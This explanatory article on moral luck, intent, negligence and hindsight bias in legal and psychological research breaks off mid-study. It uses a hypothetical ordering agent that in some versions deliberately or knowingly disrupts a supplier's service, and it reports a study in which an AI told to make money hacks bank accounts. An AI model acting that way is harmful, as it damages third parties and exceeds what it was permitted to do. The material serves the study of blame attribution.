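# Harm Severity and the Judgment That an Act Was Intentional

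## Intent, foresight, negligence and blame

In research on moral judgment, severity is how bad the harm from an act was, as distinct from whether the act did any harm. After a worse outcome, people tend to blame the actor more and to think the harm was easier to foresee. In some experiments they are also more likely to call the harm intentional. This last finding is known as the severity effect, and researchers dispute how far it holds. The subject belongs to moral psychology but uses distinctions that criminal lawyers and philosophers drew, and it matters in practice to anyone who must decide whether a damaging event was an accident or an attack. The actor may be a person, an organisation or an AI system, and the observer is whoever judges what the actor did.

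### The faulty command

Suppose a firm runs an automated agent that places orders with suppliers. One morning the agent sends a faulty command to a supplier's booking system, and the system stops. In one version of the story a standby server takes over and the service is back within a minute. In the other version the standby server had failed overnight, which nobody outside the supplier knew, and the service stays down for a day while the supplier loses orders, stock and two large customers. The command is the same in both versions, and so is everything the agent knew when it sent it. ("Knew" is a loose word for a machine. Here it means that the agent had the information and took it into account in choosing the command.)

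An observer can ask six separate things about the outage:

- Did the actor cause it?
- Did the actor aim at it?
- Did the actor foresee it?
- If not, should the actor have foreseen it?
- How much blame does the actor deserve?
- What should anyone now do: repair, compensate, punish, cut off access?

The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another. If the agent sent the command to correct an order and had no sign that doing so could stop the service, it caused the outage without aiming at it or foreseeing it. Whether it should have foreseen the outage depends on a further fact, such as whether the supplier had published a warning that the agent never consulted. If the agent read the warning and went ahead because the order was urgent, it foresaw the outage but did not aim at it. If the agent set out to stop the service but the system rejected its command, it aimed at harm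 without causing any.

The appropriate response is tied even less closely to blame or to the severity of the harm. The firm that runs the agent may owe the supplier for a day of lost business even if nobody deserves much blame, and the supplier may reasonably cut the agent off after a one-minute outage because the next one could be longer. The length of the outage affects how much harm there is to repair, but not what the agent aimed at or foresaw, because the agent sent the command before the standby server started or failed to start.

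Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychological experiments, reports that people usually assess blame in steps. They first ask whether the actor caused the harm, and then whether the actor did so intentionally. If the harm was intentional, they look for the actor's reasons, which may justify the act. If it was unintentional, they ask whether the actor could have prevented it, for instance by foreseeing it, and had an obligation to do so. In experiments that vary intention and outcome independently, an actor who meant no harm and did none gets the least blame. Accidental harm gets more blame, a failed attempt to harm still more, and a successful attempt the most. The outcome also affects blame more than it affects judgments of wrongness. Malle suggests that the two judgments are about different things. As evidence, he notes that people naturally ask how much blame someone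 deserves for what happened, but the phrase "how wrong was what happened" never appeared in the billion-word corpus of American English that he searched.

The psychologist Mark Alicke challenges this orderly picture with his culpable control model, in which an early urge to blame biases observers' judgments of cause, foresight and intent.

### Four states of mind

*Mens rea* is the state of mind that a crime requires, and criminal lawyers divide it more finely than ordinary speakers do. The standard American division comes from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted in 1962 as a pattern for legislatures. About two-thirds of the states have adopted at least parts of it, according to *Contrasting Guilty Minds* (Mott and Solomon, 2026).

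Under the Code, a person causes harm *purposely*, or *intentionally*, when causing it is his "conscious object". He causes it *knowingly* when he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. He causes it *recklessly* when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of it, and *negligently* when he should be aware of such a risk and is not. Both recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from a standard of conduct, that of a law-abiding person for recklessness and a reasonable person for negligence.

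The opinions in the Supreme Court case *Borden v. United States* (2021) give examples of three of the four mental states. A driver who steers straight at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him, does intentional harm. A getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and drives on does harm knowingly, though he would have preferred a clear road. Someone who consciously ignores the danger of driving through a neighbourhood at 80 miles an hour and runs over a child is reckless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) gives an example of negligence, in which an otherwise conscientious driver forgets to have the brakes checked and finds a child in the way when they fail. A criminal court might not consider one missed check gross negligence, though in everyday speech it is a clear case of negligence. All four drivers could cause the same injury despite their different mental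 states.

The harm from the faulty command can also take each of the four forms. It is intentional if the agent sends the command in order to stop the supplier's bookings. It is knowing if the agent sends it to push its own order through, having read that the command always stops the service. It is reckless if the agent has read that the command sometimes stops the service and has no good reason to run the risk. It is negligent if the agent has not read the notice but any careful sender would have. If there is no notice, the outage is an accident and fits none of the four. The Code would not apply to the agent in any of these cases, because its "actor" is a natural person or, where relevant, a corporation, so a prosecutor would have to ask about the engineers and the firm.

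Intentional and knowing harm differ in what the actor wanted. Knowing and reckless harm differ in how probable the actor thought the harm was, and reckless and negligent harm differ in whether the actor noticed the risk at all. In a 2023 opinion, which Ballotpedia's *Counterman v. Colorado* quotes, the Supreme Court remarked that the law does not often distinguish knowledge from purpose and that "a greater gap" separates those two from recklessness. Under the Code, proof of knowledge or purpose also satisfies a requirement of recklessness. Where a statute names no state of mind, the prosecution must show at least recklessness, so negligence suffices only if the legislature has provided for it.

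Ordinary speakers do not keep to these distinctions, which complicates any experiment that asks people whether a harm was "intentional". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that harm which the actor foresaw but did not want is neither intentional nor unintentional, and should be described with a word like "knowingly". Mott and Solomon cite evidence that laypeople instead treat acting knowingly as one way of acting intentionally. In their own five studies, participants acting as jurors were less likely to say that someone caused a harm "knowingly" when the instructions also mentioned "recklessly", whether or not they had legal definitions, and less likely to say "recklessly" when the instructions mentioned "negligently". A participant who calls an outage intentional may therefore mean only that the agent knew it would happen, and a yes-or-no question cannot show whether they mean more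 than that.

### Why the law keeps the mind apart from the harm

Under the Code, nobody is guilty of an offence without the required state of mind "with respect to each material element", and the result of the conduct is one such element. In a homicide case, the prosecutor must therefore prove the defendant's state of mind about the death as well as the death itself, because a death is compatible with all four states of mind and with pure accident.

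Mott and Solomon begin with a real case in which two campers lit a campfire in a dry forest, and it spread and did millions of dollars of damage. The punishment they deserved depended substantially on their state of mind, which could not be inferred from the acreage burned. The law considers state of mind because it shows how the actor regarded other people's safety. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a plurality in *Borden*, ranked purpose and knowledge as the most culpable mental states and described recklessness and negligence as insufficient concern with a risk of injury.

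The difference can add years to a prison sentence. Charles Borden pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon, which carried a ten-year maximum, or a fifteen-year minimum if he had three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". One of his three convictions was for reckless assault, and the Court held that it did not count. Kagan listed people convicted of reckless crimes, including a shoplifter who jumped from a mall balcony and landed on a customer. All of them had hurt someone, some seriously, but she thought few people would call them violent felons.

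Another reason to judge intent separately from the severity of the harm is that the law already accounts for severity in the charge (homicide rather than assault) and often in the sentence. If jurors also infer a more culpable state of mind from a worse harm, without other evidence of the defendant's state of mind, the same fact counts against the defendant twice.

### Intentional acts and intended harms

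The agent sent its command on purpose in every version of the story so far, but that doesn't settle whether it meant to cause the outage. The question "was it intentional?" could refer to either the command or the outage. The Code separates the two by allowing a person's purpose to concern either the nature of his conduct or its result.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh's dissent in *Borden* describes a man in a dispute who fires at his neighbour's house to scare him. A shot goes through the window and kills the neighbour. The man fired intentionally but may not have meant to kill or known that he would, and Kavanaugh supposes that he is convicted of reckless homicide. When the grade of a crime depends on the state of mind, the Model Penal Code sets it by the lowest state of mind established for any material element, so the shooter's purpose in firing does not count as a purpose to kill.

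Participants in an experiment have no such rule. Laurent and colleagues, whose work Mott and Solomon discuss, argue that this helps explain some well-known shifts in judgments of intent. In their view, context changes what participants take "intentionally" to modify, but not what the word means. If that is right, a rise in "intentional" answers need not mean that more people think the actor wanted the harm.

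An intended harm can be more severe than the agent intended. Suppose the agent did mean to stop the supplier's service, but only for a minute, to force a restart, and the outage lasted a day because the standby server was dead. An observer would be right to conclude that the agent meant to cause an outage, but the evidence would not support concluding that it meant to cost the supplier two large customers.

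### Three comparisons

Studies of outcomes and blame make different comparisons, and a result from one may not hold for another. The faulty command can illustrate each comparison.

| Comparison | One version | Other version | What the agent knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm against no harm | The system rejects the command and nothing happens | The service goes down | The same |
| Worse harm against lesser harm | The service is down for a day | The service is down for a minute | The same |
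| Predicted harm against chance harm | Down for a day, as a warning to the agent had forecast | Down for a day, with no warning | Different |

If observers blame the agent when its command causes an outage but not when the system rejects the command, they are responding to whether harm occurred. They may or may not blame the agent more for a day-long outage than for a one-minute outage. Only a comparison between worse and lesser harm tests the effect of severity. There is a similar division in research on side effects. Mott and Solomon cite one set of studies that compared harmful side effects with helpful ones, and a separate study that compared more harmful side effects with less harmful ones.

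The comparison between predicted and chance harm differs from the others because the actor's knowledge changes, so judging the predicted harm more harshly is not an error. An agent that went ahead despite a forecast of a day's outage, without good justification, was at least reckless, while one that had no forecast or other sign of danger was not.

An experiment that varies expected and actual harm together confounds the severity of the harm with what the agent was willing to bring about. For example, one group might read that the agent expected a day's outage and caused one, while another reads that it expected a minute's outage and caused that. Under the Code, recklessness depends on the "nature and degree" of the risk in the circumstances known to the actor, so a larger expected loss can make the same decision more culpable, but a larger loss that nobody could have expected does not.

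### Control and luck

That last claim rests on what philosophers call the control principle, which holds that people are morally responsible only for what depends on factors under their control. If two people differ only in things outside their control, observers should not judge them differently, so the agent would deserve no more blame for the day than for the minute. Everyday judgment does not follow this principle. Most people blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose target happened to trip as the bullet arrived, and American law generally punishes murder more than attempted murder, although the *Model Penal Code* prescribes equal punishment for attempts and completed crimes in at least some offences. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this conflict moral luck in two articles in the 1970s. Luck in how things turn out is only one of the four kinds Nagel distinguished.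 Hart asked why a criminal should get a lighter punishment because the harm he intended failed to occur, when he may be just as dangerous and wicked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Zimmerman answers that the successful murderer is responsible for more things than the unsuccessful one, but to the same degree. Others argue that observers judge the two differently because they rarely have direct access to an actor's intentions or resolve, and success is some evidence, though fallible, of a serious plan. On this view, an observer who knew for certain that the two gunmen had the same intention and resolve would no longer be inclined to judge them differently.

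## Worse outcomes and harsher blame

Experiments on outcomes and blame began in 1966, when the social psychologist Elaine Walster had students listen to a recording about a young man whose car rolled down a hill after he parked it at the top. Versions of the recording differed in how much damage the car did or could have done, but the young man's conduct was the same in all of them. Students who heard about serious consequences held him more responsible than students who heard about trivial ones.

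Walster proposed that blaming someone for a serious accident reassures the observer. It is frightening to believe that such an accident could happen to anybody, but an observer who finds someone at fault can suppose that more careful people, including the observer, are safe. Minor damage, such as a dented bumper, is not frightening, so there is less need to blame someone.

Walster failed to reproduce the result the following year, and Kelly Shaver found no effect of severity in three experiments published in 1970. Shaver did find that participants were more lenient towards an actor who resembled them. He called this defensive attribution. Observers who can imagine making the same mistake have a reason to think it excusable, since they may one day need the excuse themselves. The motive Walster proposed makes observers harsher as an accident gets worse, while Shaver's makes them more lenient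 towards people like themselves. If both operate, an experiment's result will depend partly on how far its participants identify with the actor, which could account for some of the conflicting findings.

Jennifer Robbennolt's 2000 meta-analysis found that, on average, participants held an actor more responsible for a severe outcome than for a minor one. The average effect was small, which helps explain why single experiments with a few dozen students kept missing it. *To Blame is Human* (2022), a quantitative review of studies of large-scale crises such as disasters and company scandals, also found a small positive relationship between severity and blame in most of the studies. The relationship varied with the type of crisis and the entity presented as at fault, and less with whether the researchers had asked about "blame" or "responsibility".

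Mock jurors heard a civil case based on a real accident in which an axle flew off a truck and seriously injured another driver. The truck driver's conduct strongly affected their judgments of liability, and the severity of the injuries had a smaller effect. In another experiment, more severely hurt plaintiffs were more likely to win on the same evidence of liability, but the effect disappeared when participants could not award damages. Those participants may have wanted to compensate an injured person without believing that the defendant was more at fault.

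A larger harm doesn't always bring a harsher response. The TUC, the British federation of trade unions, describes work by Loran Nordgren and Mary McDonnell on 136 American cases from 2000 to 2009, in which juries found that people from corporations had negligently exposed the public to asbestos, lead paint or toxic mould. Punitive damages were significantly lower in cases with more victims. Real cases differ in many ways besides the number of victims, but the researchers saw the same pattern in laboratory studies. People seem to judge an act more harshly when it causes a death rather than an injury, but not necessarily when it harms more people.

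### Decisions that turn out badly

Judging someone more harshly after a bad outcome can be reasonable. If a patient dies in surgery, the death may be a sign that the surgeon overlooked something. To show that people are judging wrongly, an experimenter has to rule out that possibility, as Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tried to do in five studies published in 1988.

One of their cases concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The operation succeeded in one version and the man died in the other, and participants rated the quality of the decision higher when he lived. In other studies, participants rated the decision maker as more competent, or were more willing to let him decide for them, after a good result. Baron and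 Hershey also found that participants thought better of a choice between gambles for money when the rejected option would have paid badly.

The outcome was uninformative because participants understood that they had all the relevant information available to the physician, including the 8% risk. A death is consistent with an 8% risk, so it showed neither that the figure was wrong nor that the physician had ignored anything. The death could still have given some information to a participant who privately doubted that 8% was right for this patient. But Baron and Hershey also asked some participants whether outcomes should count in such evaluations, and these participants let outcomes influence their evaluations even though they said outcomes should not count.

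This is why Baron and Hershey could speak of an outcome *bias*, whereas most of the accident studies show only an outcome effect. *Outcomes affect evaluations of decision quality*, a 2023 replication of their first experiment, again found better ratings after success than after failure. Neither experiment was about intent, since there was no suggestion that the physician wanted his patient to die.

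### Punishing harm that nobody meant

In an example from Cushman (2008), two men drive drunk in Massachusetts. Hal hits a neighbour's tree and can expect a $250 fine. Peter hits a girl playing in the snow and faces two and a half to fifteen years in prison for vehicular manslaughter. This is another case of moral luck, because the two men seem to have behaved equally badly, but giving them the same penalty seems wrong.

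Fiery Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks two mental processes conflict here. One evaluates what the actor intended. The other starts from the harm and traces it to whoever caused it. Martin and Cushman (2016) summarise the evidence in *Why we forgive what can't be controlled*. Like Malle, they report that outcomes affect judgments of blame more than judgments of wrongness, and they group punishment with blame, and permissibility and character with wrongness. Young children first take intentions into account when they judge how wrong an act was, and only later when they decide on punishment. Adults doing a second mental task at the same time get worse at telling intentional from accidental harm, but they still distinguish a successful attempt at harm from a failed one.

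Hypothetical punishments cost participants nothing, so Cushman, Anna Dreber and colleagues tested the idea with money in 2009. They used what game theorists call a "trembling hand", where a player's action can turn out differently from what the player chose. The first player divided $10 between herself and a second player by rolling one of three dice. One die favoured a selfish split, another a fair split and the third a generous one, but any die could produce any of the three. The second player saw which die the first player had picked and what she rolled, and could then add to the first player's money or take some away.

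The first player's intention was therefore visible in her choice of die, and the rest was luck. A second player who received nothing from a roll of the generous die could not reasonably suspect her of planning it. The choice of die affected how second players responded, but the roll also had a substantial effect. Control conditions suggested that second players held the first player to account for a bad roll when she had at least some control over the division.

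Martin and Cushman got a much starker result with a story based on a real accident in 2014. A teenager, Cynthia, drives through a large pile of leaves because her younger brother asks her to, and feels two bumps. Two children were hiding in the pile, and both die. In the online sample, 94% thought Cynthia deserved punishment, typically one to three years in prison. Other participants read that the bumps were sticks, and 85% of them wanted no punishment, according to the magazine Nautilus. Both groups were told that Cynthia did not know what was in the leaves. The study compares harm with no harm, so it does not test the effect of severity.

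Participants in such studies may suspect that the actor meant to cause the harm. Martin and Cushman tested this with stories in which the actor plainly did the right thing. A doctor has two treatments, one with a 66% chance of full recovery and one with a 33% chance. The doctor can publish a prestigious paper if the patient does not recover, and so has a selfish reason to pick the worse treatment. In one version, the doctor freely picks the better treatment. In the other, the patient turns out to be allergic to a medicine that the worse treatment requires, so the doctor has to use the better one. The patient fails to recover in both versions.

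Participants assigned slightly more punishment to the doctor who had chosen freely (2.93 against 2.43 on a scale from 1 to 9), but they did not think this doctor had worse intentions. A new group rated intentions on a scale from "definitely intended" the good outcome to "definitely intended" the bad one. They placed both doctors on the good side, with the free chooser closer to the good end. In a further experiment, participants rated the free chooser's moral character higher but again assigned that doctor more punishment.

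A smaller study with 95 participants compared how much intentions and outcomes affected judgments of character and punishment. For character, intentions explained about 32% of the variation and outcomes 11%. For punishment, intentions explained 13% and outcomes 26%.

Martin and Cushman take this as evidence against two familiar explanations. If a bad outcome simply put people in a bad mood about the doctor, or made the doctor's state of mind look worse in hindsight, it should also lower their opinion of the doctor's character. Neither explanation predicts more punishment for the doctor with the better character. The argument works for the difference between the two doctors, but it is weaker against a general bad mood, because outcomes did affect character ratings somewhat and all the punishment scores in the doctor experiments were near the bottom of the scale.

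Their own explanation is that punishing by results teaches people to cause less harm. *The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck (2018)*, a Harvard dissertation, likewise argues that condemning accidents is adaptive. In an earlier economic game run by Martin and Cushman, participants considered both intentions and outcomes when deciding how much to punish a partner, but almost only intentions when deciding whether to play with the partner again. A supplier hit by the faulty command might behave the same way, demanding more from the firm after a day's outage than after a minute's, but deciding whether to keep dealing with the firm based on what its agent knew.

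The doctor's case doesn't fit this theory well, though. She chose the option with the best odds, so punishing her could only teach her to choose worse next time. A tendency to punish by results might well be useful overall and still fail in a case like hers. Even if it is useful, it has no bearing on whether the actor meant the harm. Participants in these experiments could separate the question of intent from the question of punishment, and they still punished actors for bad results.

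### Seeing both endings

Harsher blame after bad luck is a common finding. Nobes et al. (2023) list eleven earlier publications, starting with Walster's, that report strong effects of outcomes on moral judgment. They add a case in which an actor got more blame and punishment when another character turned out to be an innocent family friend. But most experiments on moral luck show each participant only one ending, so participants can't notice that luck is the only difference. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, ran the experiment both with one ending per participant and with both endings.

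In the main story, a mother is about to bathe her two-year-old son when the phone rings in the next room. She tells him to stand by the tub, believes he will, and leaves for five minutes. In one version the mother, Anna, returns to find her son dead in the water, and in the other the mother, Beth, returns to find hers where she left him. One group of 196 participants each read about only one of the mothers, and another group of 95 read about both. Participants rated each mother they read about on wrongness, blame, permissibility and deserved punishment. The effect sizes below are the difference between the two mothers' average ratings, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

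| Judgment | Effect of the death when participants read one story | Effect when they read both | Share of those reading both who rated the mothers alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

When participants read both stories, every effect shrank, and the great majority blamed the two mothers equally. But over a third still wanted a different punishment for Anna than for Beth. When asked directly, only about half of a new group agreed that Anna "deserves just as much punishment" as Beth, whereas 87% agreed that she was just as blameworthy.

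Kneer and Machery repeated the exercise with a toymaker who does not test his new paint for lead, although his supplier has had problems with lead before. In the unlucky version, three children die. Again, most participants who read both versions (83%) gave the two toymakers equal blame, but only 55% gave them equal punishment. The average effect on blame was about 0.3 whether participants read one version or both, so comparing the versions did not remove the effect in this story. A minority who blamed the unlucky toymaker much more must have produced it.

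In earlier studies that let participants compare a lucky and an unlucky actor, about two thirds judged the two identically. The share probably depends on the story and on how the question is asked. Rating two people side by side may also put pressure on participants to be consistent, which would inflate the share. Kneer and Machery tried to avoid this by telling another group about a single toymaker and asking them to imagine two endings. The results were much the same, but that design also encourages consistency.

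Kneer and Machery's results conflict with Cushman's. Cushman found that outcomes strongly affect blame and punishment but only marginally affect wrongness. In Kneer and Machery's data, outcomes affected blame much as they affected wrongness, and only punishment showed a different pattern. In 2009, Francesca Gino and colleagues found that outcomes affected judgments of ethicality as much as they affected blame. The studies used different stories and different wordings ("wrong", "unethical", "should be a crime"), so the conflict may partly be a matter of vocabulary. All of them found that outcomes affect punishment.

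The comparison also helps settle when the outcome effect is a bias. Over 80% of the toymaker participants agreed that two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind are equally to blame, whatever happens by chance afterward. Someone who holds that view but blames Anna more than he would have blamed Beth is wrong by his own standard. The usual defense is that the death taught him something about how dangerous the bathroom was, and participants who read about the death did see the mother as more negligent. It is harder to call the effect on punishment a bias. The 45% who punished the two toymakers differently had both stories in front of them, and they may simply believe that punishment should depend on the harm done, as it does in the law of manslaughter. One can disagree with them, but pointing out the comparison doesn't refute them, because they have already made it.

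Another of Kneer and Machery's results matters more for intent. They asked 566 participants, each of whom read one story, what the mother had known. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that she "knew an accident would happen" averaged 2.22 when the child died and 2.25 when he did not. Ratings of whether she believed an accident was highly probable hardly differed either. The death raised ratings of wrongness by almost a full point and of punishment by about a point and a half, but it hardly changed what participants thought the mother knew or believed. However, the story states what she believed, so participants had little to infer, whereas an observer of a real accident usually isn't told what the actor believed.

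Kneer and Machery point out that people in ordinary life are in the position of the group that read one story. Anyone investigating the day-long outage sees only that outage and has to imagine the one-minute version.

### When the actor is a machine

The evidence so far concerns human actors. It might not carry over to machines, since observers may doubt that a machine can deserve blame, or may instead blame the people who built and used it.

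Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told participants about "Jarvis", who manages potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence that "can take his own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or did not. Many people suffered serious health consequences if the season was dry, but none did if it was rainy, because the rain diluted the fertilizer. After exclusions, 513 participants each read one of the twelve versions.

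Jarvis's knowledge mattered most, by a wide margin, for all three kinds of actor. When Jarvis did not know about the pollution, participants blamed the human and the company more if harm occurred than if luck prevented it. When Jarvis did know, the outcome made no significant difference for either. This fits the earlier experiments, in which most of the actors were people who did not foresee the harm.

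Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. They suggest that when real harm occurs, people want to find a human who can answer for it, and avoid letting the machine take the blame. When no harm occurs, people can blame the robot without this concern. They also worry that a machine that learned from people's blame could learn to choose riskier actions if people blamed it less after harm.

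The evidence for this reversal is thin. Each of the twelve versions had about 43 participants. The drop in blame for the robot was barely significant when it knew about the pollution (p = .047) and not significant when it did not (p = .078), with no correction for multiple comparisons. The overall finding that outcomes affect blame differently for robots than for humans and companies has stronger statistical support, but the effect is small and comes from one story about one farm.

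*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) found the opposite in a medical scenario. A hospital uses an AI system to assess emergency patients. A woman named Taylor arrives with symptoms of a heart attack, and the system classes her as non-critical. After eight hours, she either sees a doctor and gets medication, or has a heart attack and dies. The 406 participants rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and the hospital each deserved.

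The AI system, the developer and the hospital all got more blame when Taylor died. The increase was small for the AI system and the developer, with the outcome accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings, and larger for the hospital, at about 7%. A follow-up with 538 participants, which added patients with kidney failure, also found the largest effect for the hospital (8%, compared with 4% for the AI system and 3% for the developer). On the whole, participants did not think the outcome changed who had been responsible for making sure that the decision was correct. When Taylor died, they blamed the hospital more for falling short of a duty that they gave it in either case.

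There was no inverse outcome effect here, though a milder version of Stuart and Kneer's explanation could still be right. Participants could blame a hospital and a developer separately, and most of the additional blame went to an organisation, but they did not blame the machine less as a result. These results suggest that, in the faulty command case, a day-long outage would increase blame for the firm running the agent more than blame for the agent.

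Participants' opinions about whether a machine can be blamed affected how much they blamed the AI system much more than outcomes did. Lima and colleagues sorted the reasons that participants gave across three studies. Some wrote that "the AI made the judgment" and blamed it about as much as they blamed its makers and users. Others wrote things like "blame cannot be assigned to software" and gave it almost none. Once the analysis took these attitudes into account, the severity of the harm no longer had a detectable effect on blame for the machine. Because participants were so divided, average blame poorly predicts any one person's judgment, and a small change in the mix of participants could raise or lower it. This may partly explain why results differed between the farm robot and the hospital system.

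Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked about foresight as well as blame. In their basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system does so by hacking bank accounts. On scales from 0 to 100, the 50 participants blamed the AI system more than the user (78 against 45) and rated it as better able to foresee the outcome (68 against 38). When the user had explicitly asked for the hacking, the ratings reversed, with blame at 87 for the user and 47 for the system.

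Participants blamed the AI system less than a human in the same role. A human who chose to hack the accounts after an AI system had told him only to make money got 94 for blame, while an AI system that made the same choice got 74. The gap was wider when the hacking was ordered, with 87 for the human and 47 for the AI system. Adding the developer to the story lowered the ratings for the user and left those for the AI system mostly unchanged.

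Every version ends with the same hacked accounts and unspecified losses, so Carro and Lagnado's results don't show whether participants would have blamed the AI system more, or credited it with more foresight, if the theft had been larger. Participants did readily attribute foresight to a machine, at least when the story had it choosing a harmful means for itself. In the farm experiment, too, participants attributed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the human and the company, even when they could choose more guarded wording, such as that the robot merely "had information" about the pollution.

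## Hindsight and what should have been foreseen

An investigator who arrives the morning after the day-long outage knows that the supplier's standby server had already failed, which the agent did not know. Looking back, she may think a long outage was quite likely, conclude that any careful sender would have seen the danger, judge the agent negligent, and blame it. Most of this reasoning is sound, because ignoring an obvious risk is careless. Any mistake would be in her initial estimate of how likely the outage was.

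Psychologists call this mistake hindsight bias. In *Hindsight bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) describe it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty people felt before an event, and report that more than 800 papers discuss it.

### An obscure war

In *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave students a short account of fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The war could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four groups each read a different ending, presented as fact, and a fifth group read no ending. All of them then judged how probable each ending had been in light of the account. Students who read that the British had won gave that result a probability of about 57%, compared with about 34% for students who read no ending. The other endings also seemed more likely to students who read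 that they had happened, although at most one of the four endings could be true.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as if they did not know the ending. They still gave the reported ending too high a probability, and so overestimated how much they would have known without it.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and again found the bias. Seda and colleagues (2025) failed to reproduce Fischhoff's result and reported "low replicability". A public register of replications lists one success and two failures. The wider literature is more consistent. Two meta-analyses, published in 1991 and 2004, found average effects of 0.35 and 0.39 standard deviations, between small and medium by the usual convention.

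### From a flood to a careless farmer

Fischhoff's students had no actor to blame. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń examined whether the shift in perceived probability carries over to judgments of an actor, using ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants.

Their main story concerns Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer who lodges her pickers near a river that flooded two years ago. In previous years she took precautions, but no flood came. This year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. In one ending the river stays low all season. In the other, a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the lodgings overnight, and a worker and his two children die.

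In the first experiment, 169 participants each read one ending. They rated how likely a flood had been "from an objective point of view", and whether Ms. Russel had good reasons to believe there would be none. Kneer and Skoczeń used the second question to measure the risk as it looked from her position. Participants then rated whether she was aware of a substantial risk (recklessness), whether she should have been (negligence), how blameworthy she was and how much punishment she deserved.

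All six ratings were worse for Ms. Russel when the flood came. Ratings of objective likelihood rose by 0.66 standard deviations, negligence by 0.61, blame by 0.70 and punishment by 1.18. Participants who read about the deaths judged the flood more likely, even though their version described the downpour as a surprise to everyone.

Kneer and Skoczeń then used mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect passes through some other judgment. The outcome affected blame mainly by changing how participants judged the risk as Ms. Russel could see it, and then how negligent they thought she was. Once the analysis included those two judgments, the outcome had no significant effect of its own on blame. About two thirds of its effect on punishment, however, was direct, so participants punished Ms. Russel partly for the carelessness they inferred and partly for the deaths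 themselves.

Mediation analysis can't establish that people reasoned in this order. The same participants gave all the ratings in one sitting, and the questions about likelihood always came first. The endings also differed in more than luck, since a river that stays low all season is some evidence that the risk was small that year. Like the leaf-pile study, this one compares harm with no harm rather than more severe harm with less severe harm.

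Kneer and Skoczeń repeated every experiment with a second story. John tests a newly repaired car by speeding through an intersection on a highway that is usually deserted, and either meets nobody or hits a car and injures its driver. The outcome again affected blame by changing how participants judged the risk as John could see it, and in turn how negligent they thought he was. Their ratings of his recklessness did not change (0.05 standard deviations, far from significant). When John hit someone, participants thought he should have been more aware of the danger, but not that he had been more aware.

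### Three remedies

If the trouble starts with the probability, correcting the probability should also correct the judgments that depend on it. Kneer and Skoczeń tried this in three ways:

- **Estimating first.** Participants rated the likelihood of a flood before they learned the ending, then rated it again afterwards.
- **Considering the other ending.** Participants read both possible endings and then learned which one had occurred.
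- **Hearing from an expert.** Participants read that the case had gone to court, where an expert witness put the chance of a flood that year at 5%.

The table gives the effect of the outcome in the flood story, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks an effect that was not statistically significant.

| Judgment | No remedy | Estimating first | Other ending | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective likelihood | 0.66 | 0.57 | not significant | 0.10* |
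| Risk as the farmer could see it | 0.78 | 0.49 | not significant | 0.25* |
| Recklessness | 0.33 | 0.12* | not significant | 0.03* |
| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.46 | not significant | 0.28* |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Asking participants for an estimate before they learned the outcome helped little; they still revised it afterwards. When Kneer and Skoczeń pooled the two stories, this remedy significantly reduced the effect on only two judgments, the risk as the actor could see it and punishment. It would also be hard to use in practice, since investigators normally learn about an accident only after it has happened.

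Considering the other ending worked much better. Compared with a group in the same experiment that read a single ending, it cut the outcome's effect on blame by about half and its effect on punishment by more than half. In the speeding story, no significant effect on blame remained. This may be because people who struggle to imagine how events could have gone differently infer that the actual outcome must have been the most likely. Kneer and Skoczeń supplied the alternative, but an investigator who has to think of one and finds it difficult might become more biased.

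When an expert told participants that the likelihood of a flood was 5%, their ratings of likelihood, recklessness and negligence no longer differed significantly by outcome. Blame and punishment still depended on the outcome, though less than before. Over half of the participants rated the objective likelihood of a flood above 5%, so many either missed the expert's figure or did not accept it.

An expert's figure therefore strongly influences who looks negligent, and Kneer and Skoczeń urge care in choosing the expert. In American and British courts, the opposing parties present their own experts. An expert who already knows about the flood may also have hindsight bias, and the court would then only replace the jurors' bias with the expert's.

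### Filling in the carelessness

The flood story gives fairly little detail about how carefully Ms. Russel weighed the danger. Nobes and colleagues argue that this is typical of experiments on accidents, and that participants fill the gap by assuming carelessness. They cite a study with three versions of the leaf-pile story, in which Cynthia was careful, careless, or not described either way. Participants judged her as negligent when the story left out how careful she was as when it described her as careless.

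Their own experiments use the story of Peter Garmess, who comes home early, hears noises upstairs and kills a man in his daughter's bedroom. Depending on the version, the man is a burglar or the daughter's boyfriend, who had keys, and Garmess uses a gun or a baseball bat. The 300 participants, most of them British, rated Garmess on scales from 0 to 10.

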